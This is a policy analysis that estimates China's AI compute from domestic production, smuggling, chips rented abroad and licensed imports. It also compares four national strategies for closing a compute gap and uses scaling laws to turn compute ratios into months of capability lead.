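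For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He added 50% because he suspected that laboratories underreport their compute use, then scaled the result up to cover 20 developers and several kinds of model, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. He divided this by 2,336 hours, the time a chip provides if it trains models for four months a year and is busy 80% of that time, to get 128,000 H100e for training.

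The match with Zakaria's total is weaker evidence than it looks because Corvino's range, 1.9 to 5.6 million chips, is so wide that almost any plausible count would have fallen within it.

His final step also seems to correct for idle chips twice. The 558,000 H100e that he divides by 20% already includes idle chips, both for inference and for training. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, he should divide only the number of working chips, which is 237,000 for inference and an average of 34,000 for training. That gives a total of about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

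### Huawei's output

Chinese chip production has grown since April, but it remains small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e. That is nearly as much compute as all the Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's count. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in compute.

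Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and 510,000 rely on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

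The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes more generous assumptions about production and reaches a similar result. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would be about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The label "Chinese-made" is also slightly misleading. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Some of China's domestic compute therefore came from foreign suppliers it may not be able to use again.

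### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a rare case where outsiders can check an estimate with satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses these images to trace its construction, and counts a building as operational once it is complete and the fans on its cooling towers are turning. By that test, the first building started operating in June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August.

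Epoch AI estimated the site's power by measuring the cooling units and calculating how much heat they could remove. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI then compared the result with the site's electrical substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). It concluded that the three buildings use 170 MW of IT power and hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips. Together, the chips provide 81,000 H100e, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

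Horinger gets about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200, so comparing the two countries by power overstates China's relative compute. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian report, cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis of 24 GW of working data-centre capacity in China and 56 GW in the United States. That is 43% of the American capacity, but the customs data imply that China has only about a seventh of the American compute. The power figures also appear to include ordinary data centres.

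Horinger is also useful for interpreting China's official statistics. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a Bulgarian report, puts China's AI compute at 2,592 exaFLOP/s at the end of September 2026. An exaFLOP/s is a million trillion operations per second. The total is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit.

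The 16-bit reading is more likely. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports an official figure of 146 exaFLOP/s of AI compute for the whole Horinger development zone, which has 62 data-centre projects. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site there alone has 160 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits. One site can't exceed the zone's total, so the official figure is probably for 16-bit compute, unless it dates from before the third building opened. A total of 2.6 million H100e would also fit other evidence, which suggests that chips inside China make up 8% to 11% of world compute.

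### Chips rented abroad

In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. By November, its estimate had fallen to about a fifth, because the rest of China's supply had grown much faster. ChinaTalk now puts the rented chips at about 1.2 million H100e, slightly above its April figure. If that is a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million H100e.

In October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated a lower total of 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million that Chinese companies access through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that smuggled chips make up another fifth of that total, or roughly 900,000 H100e.

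ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two belong to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from a single technology company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance.

Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If the rented total is now 1.2 million, it was probably about 500,000 at the start of the year. The April estimate of just over a million was therefore probably too high, or it included clusters not yet running.

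The true number could be very different, because analysts find these sites mainly through press reports and tenders. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e, with the lower figure more likely. The amount China rents may also shrink, because the United States began requiring licences in November for chips in foreign data centres that rent substantial compute to Chinese companies.

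Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they are in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about a third of the compute that Chinese laboratories could use to train their most advanced models. This newer view is more convincing than Zakaria's view in April that long-distance delays would probably rule out large training runs on rented chips, because a company can run the whole job inside one foreign data centre. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, also found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading Chinese models, and Chinese laboratories can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them.

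### Licensed sales

Since January 2026, the United States has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China case by case. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* cites figures from a US House committee showing that, between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to buy. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so adding the approved chips to Zakaria's figure for Chinese-made compute would nearly double it.

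Few of the AI chips the US approved for sale to China seem to have arrived. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Nvidia had delivered none by May, and in July an American official said very few had shipped. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales in the quarter to October, then stopped shipping.

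Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, where the government wants companies to buy Chinese chips. That quarter's sales of $2.4 billion cannot account for all of them, because that would buy only about 70,000 chips at the H100's original price of $34,000. If all 600,000 are in Hong Kong and Beijing lets them in, compute inside China would rise by about 25%.

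### What each total counts

| Estimate | Date of the count | Chips it includes | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, without smuggling | End of 2025 | Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | About 1.2 million |
| Epoch AI, with smuggling | End of 2025 | The same plus smuggled chips | About 1.9 million |
| ChinaTalk, from chips | April 2026 | All four groups | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) |
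| ChinaTalk, from workloads | April 2026 | Whatever chips China's AI services need | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million) |
| Chinese official figure | September 2026 | Probably only chips in China | About 2.6 million, if 16-bit |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | All four groups | 4.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | All four groups | About 6 million (implied) |

Without rented chips, Zakaria's total falls to 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's 1.9 million. The totals are close partly because Zakaria took his figures for Nvidia and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to its totals only on 30 April, so earlier versions of its ownership data leave them out.

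The most important unknown about compute inside China is the share of smuggling that investigators have detected. For all the compute that Chinese companies can use, the number of chips they rent is a more important unknown. That number would be much easier to find out, because data-centre operators know their direct customers. Zakaria argues that the US government should require cloud companies to identify their customers. Even then, some Chinese companies could hide behind intermediaries.

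## Four views of what a country should do about a compute gap

China is short of AI chips, and its government wants companies to buy Chinese ones, while those companies also rent American chips abroad. Buying Chinese chips leaves the country with less compute now in the hope of independence later. Renting provides compute sooner, but a foreign government can stop it. Other countries with a compute gap face a similar choice.

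Policymakers and analysts mostly recommend one of four courses: build and own capacity at home, stay ahead of a rival, secure access through allies and cloud companies, or concentrate on using AI well. A government can combine them, as the US Defense Department does. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department, Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to invest in more compute, listed computing among America's main advantages over its adversaries, and told commanders to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". But money is limited, and the courses rest on different beliefs about what compute does and who can take it away.

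### Build and own capacity at home

People who want a country to own its compute argue that the state will soon be unable to work without AI. Models that select targets, plan supplies or run public services need compute every day. If a foreign company owns that compute, or it is located abroad, someone else can cut off access. This is most likely in a crisis, when other customers will also want more compute. A large data centre takes years to build, so the government has to pay for capacity it controls before a crisis begins.

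*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares dependence on foreign AI to flying from borrowed aircraft carriers, which the lender can take back. It proposes measuring a country's independence partly by dividing the compute it controls by all the compute it uses. A country with 100,000 H100e of its own and 300,000 borrowed from abroad would score 0.25. But a country with 1,000 H100e of its own and no foreign access would score a perfect 1, so the ratio needs to be read alongside the country's total compute, which Clancy and Naugle track separately. They assume that national power in AI depends on that total, but do not test this with their model.

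Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presented its case to a House subcommittee in May in *Written Statement for the Record*. He said that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February. He also cited estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and compute infrastructure in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States. He argued that America's adversaries can win only by "controlling the means of AI production".

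He proposes the AI Arsenal, a plan for military compute at three sizes. The table's last column shows how much compute each size would have if it ran Nvidia GB200s. The power figures cover only the computing equipment.

| Tier | Power | Intended work | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| National centres | 100 MW or more | Training the largest models on classified data | 121,000 H100e or more |
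| Regional centres | 10 MW or more | Adapting models to a region, such as its dialects or military equipment | 12,000 H100e or more |
| Tactical units | Up to 1 MW | Analysing drone footage and signals near the fighting, with no outside connection | Up to 1,200 H100e |

A national centre of the minimum size would have about a tenth of the compute at Colossus 2. The government would have to build centres much bigger than 100 MW to train models as large as the leading commercial ones.

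The US Department of Defense wants to replace scattered groups of GPUs with hardened data centres accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official calls the initiative "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". Congress has not approved the nearly $30 billion, and according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, analysts think the party-line bill meant to fund part of the defence request is probably dead.

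The Pentagon also relies on private owners. Stanley plans to use commercial capacity during construction, because new infrastructure takes three to five years to build. Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) reports that the department is leasing land to private developers under a 2025 executive order. In March it chose the Carlyle Group and CyrusOne for sites in Texas and Utah. The government owns only the land, but a private data centre on an American base is much harder for Iran to hit than one in Bahrain. The attacks in the Gulf are therefore a better argument for keeping compute at home than for state ownership, since a government-owned building in Bahrain would have been just as exposed.

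In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue for public control on other grounds. In February the administration blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to loosen restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military then struggled to remove those models from critical systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, concluded that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". Toh and Mullins think the problem is wider than one supplier. They argue that the military has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions because it mostly rents its AI.

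One view is that the government should rebuild its own capacity to develop and maintain key parts of its AI infrastructure, starting with its data systems, and accept the higher initial cost. It could still buy commercial technology. More government data centres would do little to reduce its dependence on vendors. For example, Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, the platform that many American targeting operations use, and would still own the software if the Pentagon ran it on its own chips.

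Australia and Canada have much less compute, so proposals there combine military and civilian use. The Strategist's *Needed* (2025), an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), calls for a "sovereign computing zone" in the Northern Territory, where gas and solar plants could power it. Classified work would run in isolated sections under federal control, and universities and companies would use the rest. Some capacity would stay in reserve for cyberattacks or worldwide cloud failures. Industry, allies and Australian pension funds would share the cost with the government.

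The article says the zone could be ready in ten years. Leading chips are used for frontier training for much less time than that, so the government would have to plan for chips that do not exist yet. The article also measures the gap by comparing the Top500 scores of Australia's fastest supercomputer (27 petaFLOP/s) and an American one (1,742 petaFLOP/s), but these scores are a poor guide to AI computing capacity.

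*Establishing a Dual-use, Military-Civilian AI Compute Capability for Canada* (Henningsmoen, 2025) proposes using the same chips for military and civilian purposes. In peacetime, students, researchers and entrepreneurs would get cheap access to them. In an emergency, the government would redirect the compute to the armed forces, or lend it to NATO allies, disaster relief or UN peacekeepers. The main premise is that compute may be difficult or impossible to buy once a crisis has begun. The advantage over a purely military reserve is that expensive chips would not sit idle for years while they became obsolete.

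He would pay for the reserve out of Canada's NATO commitment. Members have agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035, including 1.5% on related infrastructure. For Canada, that 1.5% would be about C$70.8 billion a year. One percent of that would be C$708 million a year, compared with an average of C$400 million under its existing C$2 billion, five-year compute strategy.

Henningsmoen does not say how big the reserve should be or what would allow the military to take it over. The takeover conditions matter more, because the reserve is only useful if its civilian users can give it up quickly. A university can postpone an experiment, but a company using the reserve to serve customers would have to shut down its product or find other compute during a shortage. The government would probably need to limit the reserve to work that can wait, or offer cheaper access to users who accept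 interruptions.

European proposals focus on construction time. *Special Compute Zones*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, says permits for data centres can take more than four years, while xAI built what was then the world's largest AI supercomputer in four months. It proposes zones with a single permit office and a legal deadline of 180 days. Projects that met clear environmental and technical standards would go ahead by default. Many zones would be on old industrial land, especially at closed coal plants, which already have large grid connections. Some would be reserved for highly secured facilities that run health, defence and election systems.

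One concern behind the proposal is that American law can compel American companies to hand over data they hold in Europe. But an American cloud company could also apply for a faster permit to build in one of these zones. Unless the rules also restricted ownership, the zones would solve the problem of where data centers are located but not this legal problem.

All these proposals depend on the claims that foreign or rented compute is likely to fail when a country needs it most and that the country's own data centres would keep working in the same crisis. Those centres would still need electricity, spare parts and protection from attack, and nearly all their chips would come from one Taiwanese manufacturer.

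### Keep or widen the lead over a rival

The United States already has most of the world's AI compute, so its policy deals with China's supply as much as its own. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "wins". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes the speech as an example of language that distorts how people understand AI and misdirects public concern. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to be improved more slowly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Stanley rejected such calls as "unilateral disarmament" and said the United States must maintain its dominance.

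IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, gives the most detailed argument for protecting the lead:

1. AI gives a country economic and military power, and training and running advanced AI takes large amounts of compute.
2. China is strong in most other inputs. It has more new science and engineering PhDs than the United States and several times the electricity generation, and its laboratory DeepSeek has matched American efficiency.
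3. Compute is America's main advantage, because American and allied companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the machines that produce them.
4. Selling advanced chips to China would therefore give away the one input that China cannot soon supply for itself, and could leave fewer chips for American buyers.

The report responded to a proposal the administration was considering in October 2025 to sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. Halving the performance would be a weak restriction, since a Chinese company could buy twice as many chips and link them together. IFP estimated that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster of equal computing power.

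IFP calculated the effect on the American lead by converting each country's expected 2026 supply into B300 equivalents. American companies would make 6.89 million, and buyers in the United States would get three quarters of them, or 5.17 million. Chinese companies would make 167,000. If no American chips reached China, the United States would therefore gain 31 times as much compute as China that year. If smugglers took 4% of American production, China's supply would rise to about 443,000 and the ratio would fall to about 11. With B30A sales at a level IFP considered conservative, the ratio would be 4. In the most extreme case, in which other American companies also sold China comparable chips, China would gain slightly more compute than the United States.

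These ratios cover new chips in a single year, not each country's total, and they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The most favourable ratio also now looks too high. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. On IFP's figures, a B300 is worth nearly four H100s, so Huawei's output would equal at least 220,000 B300s and lower that ratio from 31 to about 23.

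IFP recommended against selling the B30A and wanted tighter limits on the equipment China needs to make its own chips. It called for a complete ban on exports to China of deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. It also wanted stricter enforcement of the controls on high-bandwidth memory.

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales would take customers away from Huawei and slow China's progress towards independence. IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand anyway, and that Beijing would protect Huawei's market whatever the United States sold. Events have since supported the second point, as few of the H200s that Washington approved for sale seem to have entered mainland China. IFP also predicted that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia imports would probably be short-lived or become narrower, but a year later they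 are still holding up a large number of chips. The restrictions weaken the case for selling, because the sales have done little to displace Huawei, but they also mean that approving the sales has so far reduced the US lead less than IFP feared.

The other half of this strategy is to build faster. Hegseth's memorandum calls for using the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in American AI, and the leases on military land serve the same purpose. Only the United States can follow this strategy in full, since it has both the largest stock of compute and influence over the companies that make the chips. The strategy also affects countries outside the rivalry. Under the new American licensing rules for foreign data centres, a Malaysian operator may have to consider Washington's views when choosing customers.

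A rival can also respond in kind. In Clancy and Naugle's model, each country can add to its own chips, electricity, water and skilled workers or try to reduce its rival's, and competition over relative power can become an arms race. A country that gains the lead therefore gives its rival a stronger reason to attack its data centres.

The case for a lead depends on extra compute making AI enough better to matter in war or business. If a country with a tenth of the compute can train or copy models that are nearly as good, a 10-to-1 lead matters much less than it appears to. IFP cites DeepSeek's efficiency as a reason to guard the compute advantage, but a sceptic could cite it as evidence that the advantage matters less. The controls must also work well enough to hold down China's total compute, which smuggling and foreign rentals make difficult.

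### Secure access through allies and commercial providers

Most governments cannot lead in compute, and many could not afford full independence. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, calls self-sufficiency unrealistic for most economies. Annual investment in AI infrastructure could exceed $400 billion by 2030. Even a country that paid for its own data centres would depend on foreign suppliers such as Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

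The World Economic Forum therefore concludes that a government should choose its dependencies carefully instead of trying to remove them all. The government would keep the most sensitive work at home and use trusted partners for the rest, under agreements it could enforce. The Forum describes a range of options, from shared infrastructure with reliable partners to extensive domestic ownership, and expects most countries to combine the two.

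The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United Kingdom and advises it not to compete in frontier training. The institute expects fewer than five countries to have the money, compute and power to train the most advanced models by 2030. Under the most aggressive forecasts, a single cluster could cost $1 trillion and need 100 GW by then, more than all of Britain's power stations can supply. British industry also pays about four times as much for electricity as American industry.

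It supports dividing the country's compute into three tiers, an idea from the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Sovereign compute is capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, domestic compute belongs to private companies in Britain, and international compute comes through agreements with partner countries. Data on national security, health or nuclear power may be too sensitive to send abroad, and public services that rely on AI need compute that stays available. Britain could run much of its other computing in partner countries.

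The institute says Britain has about 3% of the world's computing power, or 1.8 GW, but acknowledges that much of this is not optimised for AI. Meeting the government's target of at least 6 GW of AI capacity by 2030 would therefore require building far more than the 4.2 GW difference.

Smaller states can also get more from their money by pooling compute, especially for training. Five countries that would each have built a cluster of 40,000 H100e could instead build one of 200,000, roughly the size of the world's largest in March 2025, and each use all of it for about ten weeks a year. The European Union plans something similar at a larger scale, with €20 billion for a network of "AI gigafactories". Pooling helps less with inference, because a public service or an army needs its share of the compute every day. The partners would also have to agree in advance whose work came first in an emergency.

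A government could secure computing capacity abroad by setting up a digital embassy, a data centre or part of one in a host country that agrees to treat the data and systems inside as subject to the guest country's law. A state with little land or power could run its models where both are cheap, and the host's police and courts could not simply demand the data. The World Economic Forum has published a framework for such agreements, which it presents as a way to extend a country's infrastructure beyond its borders.

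A legal agreement can restrain the host government only while that government chooses to honour it. The host still controls the data centre's electricity, its cables and the land around it, and an enemy of the host can attack the building. A country that had placed its compute in the UAE before the Iranian attacks would have been exposed to a war in which it might have had no part. So a digital embassy in a safe and friendly country probably protects a state better against a cloud company or a foreign court than against a military crisis.

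The case for shared access depends on allies and companies keeping their commitments under pressure, or on a court or government being able to make them. Supporters of domestic ownership believe the opposite, so evidence on this point would shift the debate more than any other. Access also depends on compute being available. When rental prices are rising, as they were in early 2026, a country with a contract for future capacity is much safer than one that expects to find it when needed.

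### Put adoption first

Some researchers think the main obstacles to benefiting from AI are in the organisations that use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast it transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years, so patients will see much of the benefit only if regulators and researchers also find faster ways to test drugs.

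Their argument is about society in general, and applying it to a compute gap extends it. If hospitals, companies and ministries are slow to change how they work, a country that doubles its compute will see little benefit at first. Training staff, organizing data and revising old procedures would get more value from the chips it already has. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a country can use good models without having the compute to train them.

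Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expected the transformation to take decades because so many things have to go right between a better model and a useful result. The standard precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big improvements came decades later, when engineers redesigned whole factories around many small motors.

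Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the related argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than from leading the industry that invents it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the stronger economy because it spread machine-based manufacturing more widely, helped by a large supply of trained mechanical engineers. By this reasoning, a government with a compute gap should spend more on engineers and technical education and worry less about owning the largest cluster.

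Kapoor and colleagues take one possible exception seriously. If AI systems can do AI research, a country with more compute could improve its models faster, use the better models for more research, and pull further ahead. In the researchers' first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading AI agents. But the researchers note that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models. A different result would considerably strengthen the argument for a compute lead.

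Military supporters of adoption see similar obstacles. Stanley told Congress that excellent image-recognition models "mean nothing" if analysts have to move between eight disconnected screens. When Pentagon staff got access to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, the number using AI rose from about 80,000 to as many as 2 million a week by September. The rise came before Congress had funded the AI Arsenal, which suggests that most of them had mainly lacked a usable product. Hegseth's memorandum also addresses access to data, ordering military organisations to catalogue their data and to justify any refusal to share it with the chief digital and AI officer within seven days.

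Funding for software is another obstacle. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, says most AI tools for military commands come out of the same operations accounts that pay for training and repairs, which the war with Iran has drained. The White House's emergency budget request in June had no dedicated funding for AI software, and he wants Congress to add some. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and acknowledges the company's commercial interest in the proposal. By his argument, even if a command had access to plenty of compute, it could still be unable to buy the tools that use it.

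Adoption-first spending also includes small computers close to the user. A drone or command vehicle that runs its own model can keep working when an enemy jams its connection to a distant data centre. Stanley's tactical units serve this purpose, although the plan they belong to also includes very large data centres. The World Economic Forum expects more civilian computing to move closer to the user too, partly because some sensitive data cannot legally or safely be sent to a central cloud.

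Successful adoption raises demand for compute, however, so a country that starts without a shortage could develop one. Stanley reported that during the war with Iran the number of users grew fourfold and the amount of data their AI systems consumed each day grew eightfold, so consumption per user roughly doubled. The Tony Blair Institute also recommends that Britain concentrate on using AI, but it still wants the country to build much more capacity because adoption raises demand.

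This view is therefore right only if most users are not currently limited by compute and a country can add more later without serious harm from the delay. The second condition would be hard to meet if data centres take five years to build or if other countries have already bought the available chips.

### The facts on which the views divide

People who disagree about policy here often disagree about one of these questions:

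- **How much more capable does extra compute make a country's AI?** The case for export controls needs a large effect. A small one would favour adoption, since a country with fewer chips could still use nearly the best models.
- **What does a shortage cost companies and researchers?** If it stops them from using AI, access is urgent. If most of them have other problems, subsidised data centres could stand partly empty.
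- **Which military tasks need large data centres?** The Pentagon's national centres make sense if armed forces must train very large models on secret data. Small computers near the fighting may be enough if most of the work is inference.
- **Can a government find the power, land and money in time?** A plan for ownership that takes ten years to complete leaves the country dependent on others in the meantime.
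- **Can it protect the data centres it builds?** One large national site may be easier to guard than many small ones, but its loss would be much more serious.
- **Who can actually cut off a country's compute or demand its data?** The answer determines whether a contract with an ally or a cloud company is a reasonable substitute for ownership.

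## Does more compute make a country's AI more capable?

More compute makes a country's AI more capable, but each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, yet Chinese models are only about half a year behind. Because capability grows with the logarithm of compute, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of only about a year. Analysts disagree about why the actual lead is even smaller, and especially about how much Chinese laboratories gain by copying American models.

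### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Developers score its predictions with a number called the loss, which gets smaller as the predictions improve. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of training compute:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the number of operations in the training run, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Such relationships are called scaling laws. The OpenAI team estimated b at about 0.05. Later versions add a fixed amount to the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly.

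With b at 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, an 11% reduction. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

ln(loss) = ln(a) − b × ln(C)

On logarithmic scales, a model's loss falls in a straight line as compute rises. If a model's ability follows the logarithm of its loss, moving from 1,000 chips to 10,000 improves the model as much as moving from 10,000 to 100,000.

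The effect of compute on capability is less certain than its effect on word prediction, which is what scaling laws describe. A model with an 11% lower loss, or prediction error, is not 11% better at medicine or programming. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, and the 2020 scaling law does not cover it. The evidence that capability grows with the logarithm of compute is mostly historical, since steady gains in capability have accompanied exponential growth in compute.

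### Converting a compute ratio into months

The logarithmic rule converts a compute advantage into a lead in time. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let g be the yearly growth of effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvement in algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute.

Suppose the leader has effective compute E today, the follower has E/R, and both grow by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower has (E/R) × g^t. It reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R, which happens after ln(R) / ln(g) years. In months:

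lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. A common estimate is that better algorithms add another threefold. On that basis, effective compute grows by a factor (g) of 12 to 15 a year. At g = 13, a country with 16 times as much compute as another (R = 16) has a lead of 12 × ln 16 / ln 13, or about 13 months.

| Compute ratio (R) | No algorithmic progress (g = 4.5) | Threefold a year (g = 13) | Tenfold a year (g = 45) |
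|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 months | 3.2 months | 2.2 months |
| 4 | 11.1 months | 6.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 10 | 18.4 months | 10.8 months | 7.3 months |
| 16 | 22.1 months | 13.0 months | 8.7 months |
| 100 | 36.7 months | 21.5 months | 14.5 months |

Each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months to the lead, about three if g is 13. Faster progress shortens this lead because the follower reaches any given level sooner, but the gap in capability on a given day stays the same.

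IFP reached a similar figure, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* It put the ratio at 16, counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, and calculated a lead of about 13 months from how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past. The two estimates do not independently confirm each other, because they rely on the same kind of reasoning. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports an observed lag half as long, with the best Chinese models scoring about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. IFP attributes the difference between the calculated and observed lags to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

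IFP's own figures vary. Its August 2026 report on the automation of AI research gives a compute advantage of 10 to 1 and a lead of eight months. IFP adds that, by an industry estimate, stopping unauthorised distillation could lengthen the lead by about seven months, to about 15. With g at 13, a 10-fold compute advantage gives a lead of only about 11 months, and a 15-month lead would require a ratio of about 25. The evidence supports an estimate of roughly a year for the lead from compute alone, but nothing more precise.

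### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Analysts usually measure how far Chinese models lag American ones by finding the most recent leading American model that a Chinese model can match, then counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests on one scale. It finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145, and their uncertainty ranges did not overlap.

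A related measure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* draws many random samples from the test results and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the earlier leader in at least 5% of them. This test is lenient because an open model passes unless there is strong evidence that it is worse. If the open model's central score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows from four months to six.

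The UK's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, comparing open with closed models is now much the same as comparing Chinese with American ones. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* described Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese model.

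The gap may have widened since then. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Epoch AI had placed the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released the stronger Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

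Some measurements make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. On the Arena leaderboard, where users vote for the better of two answers, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023, according to Stanford figures cited by War on the Rocks. But users often cannot tell two good answers to an easy question apart, so the lead can shrink even if one model is much better at hard tasks.

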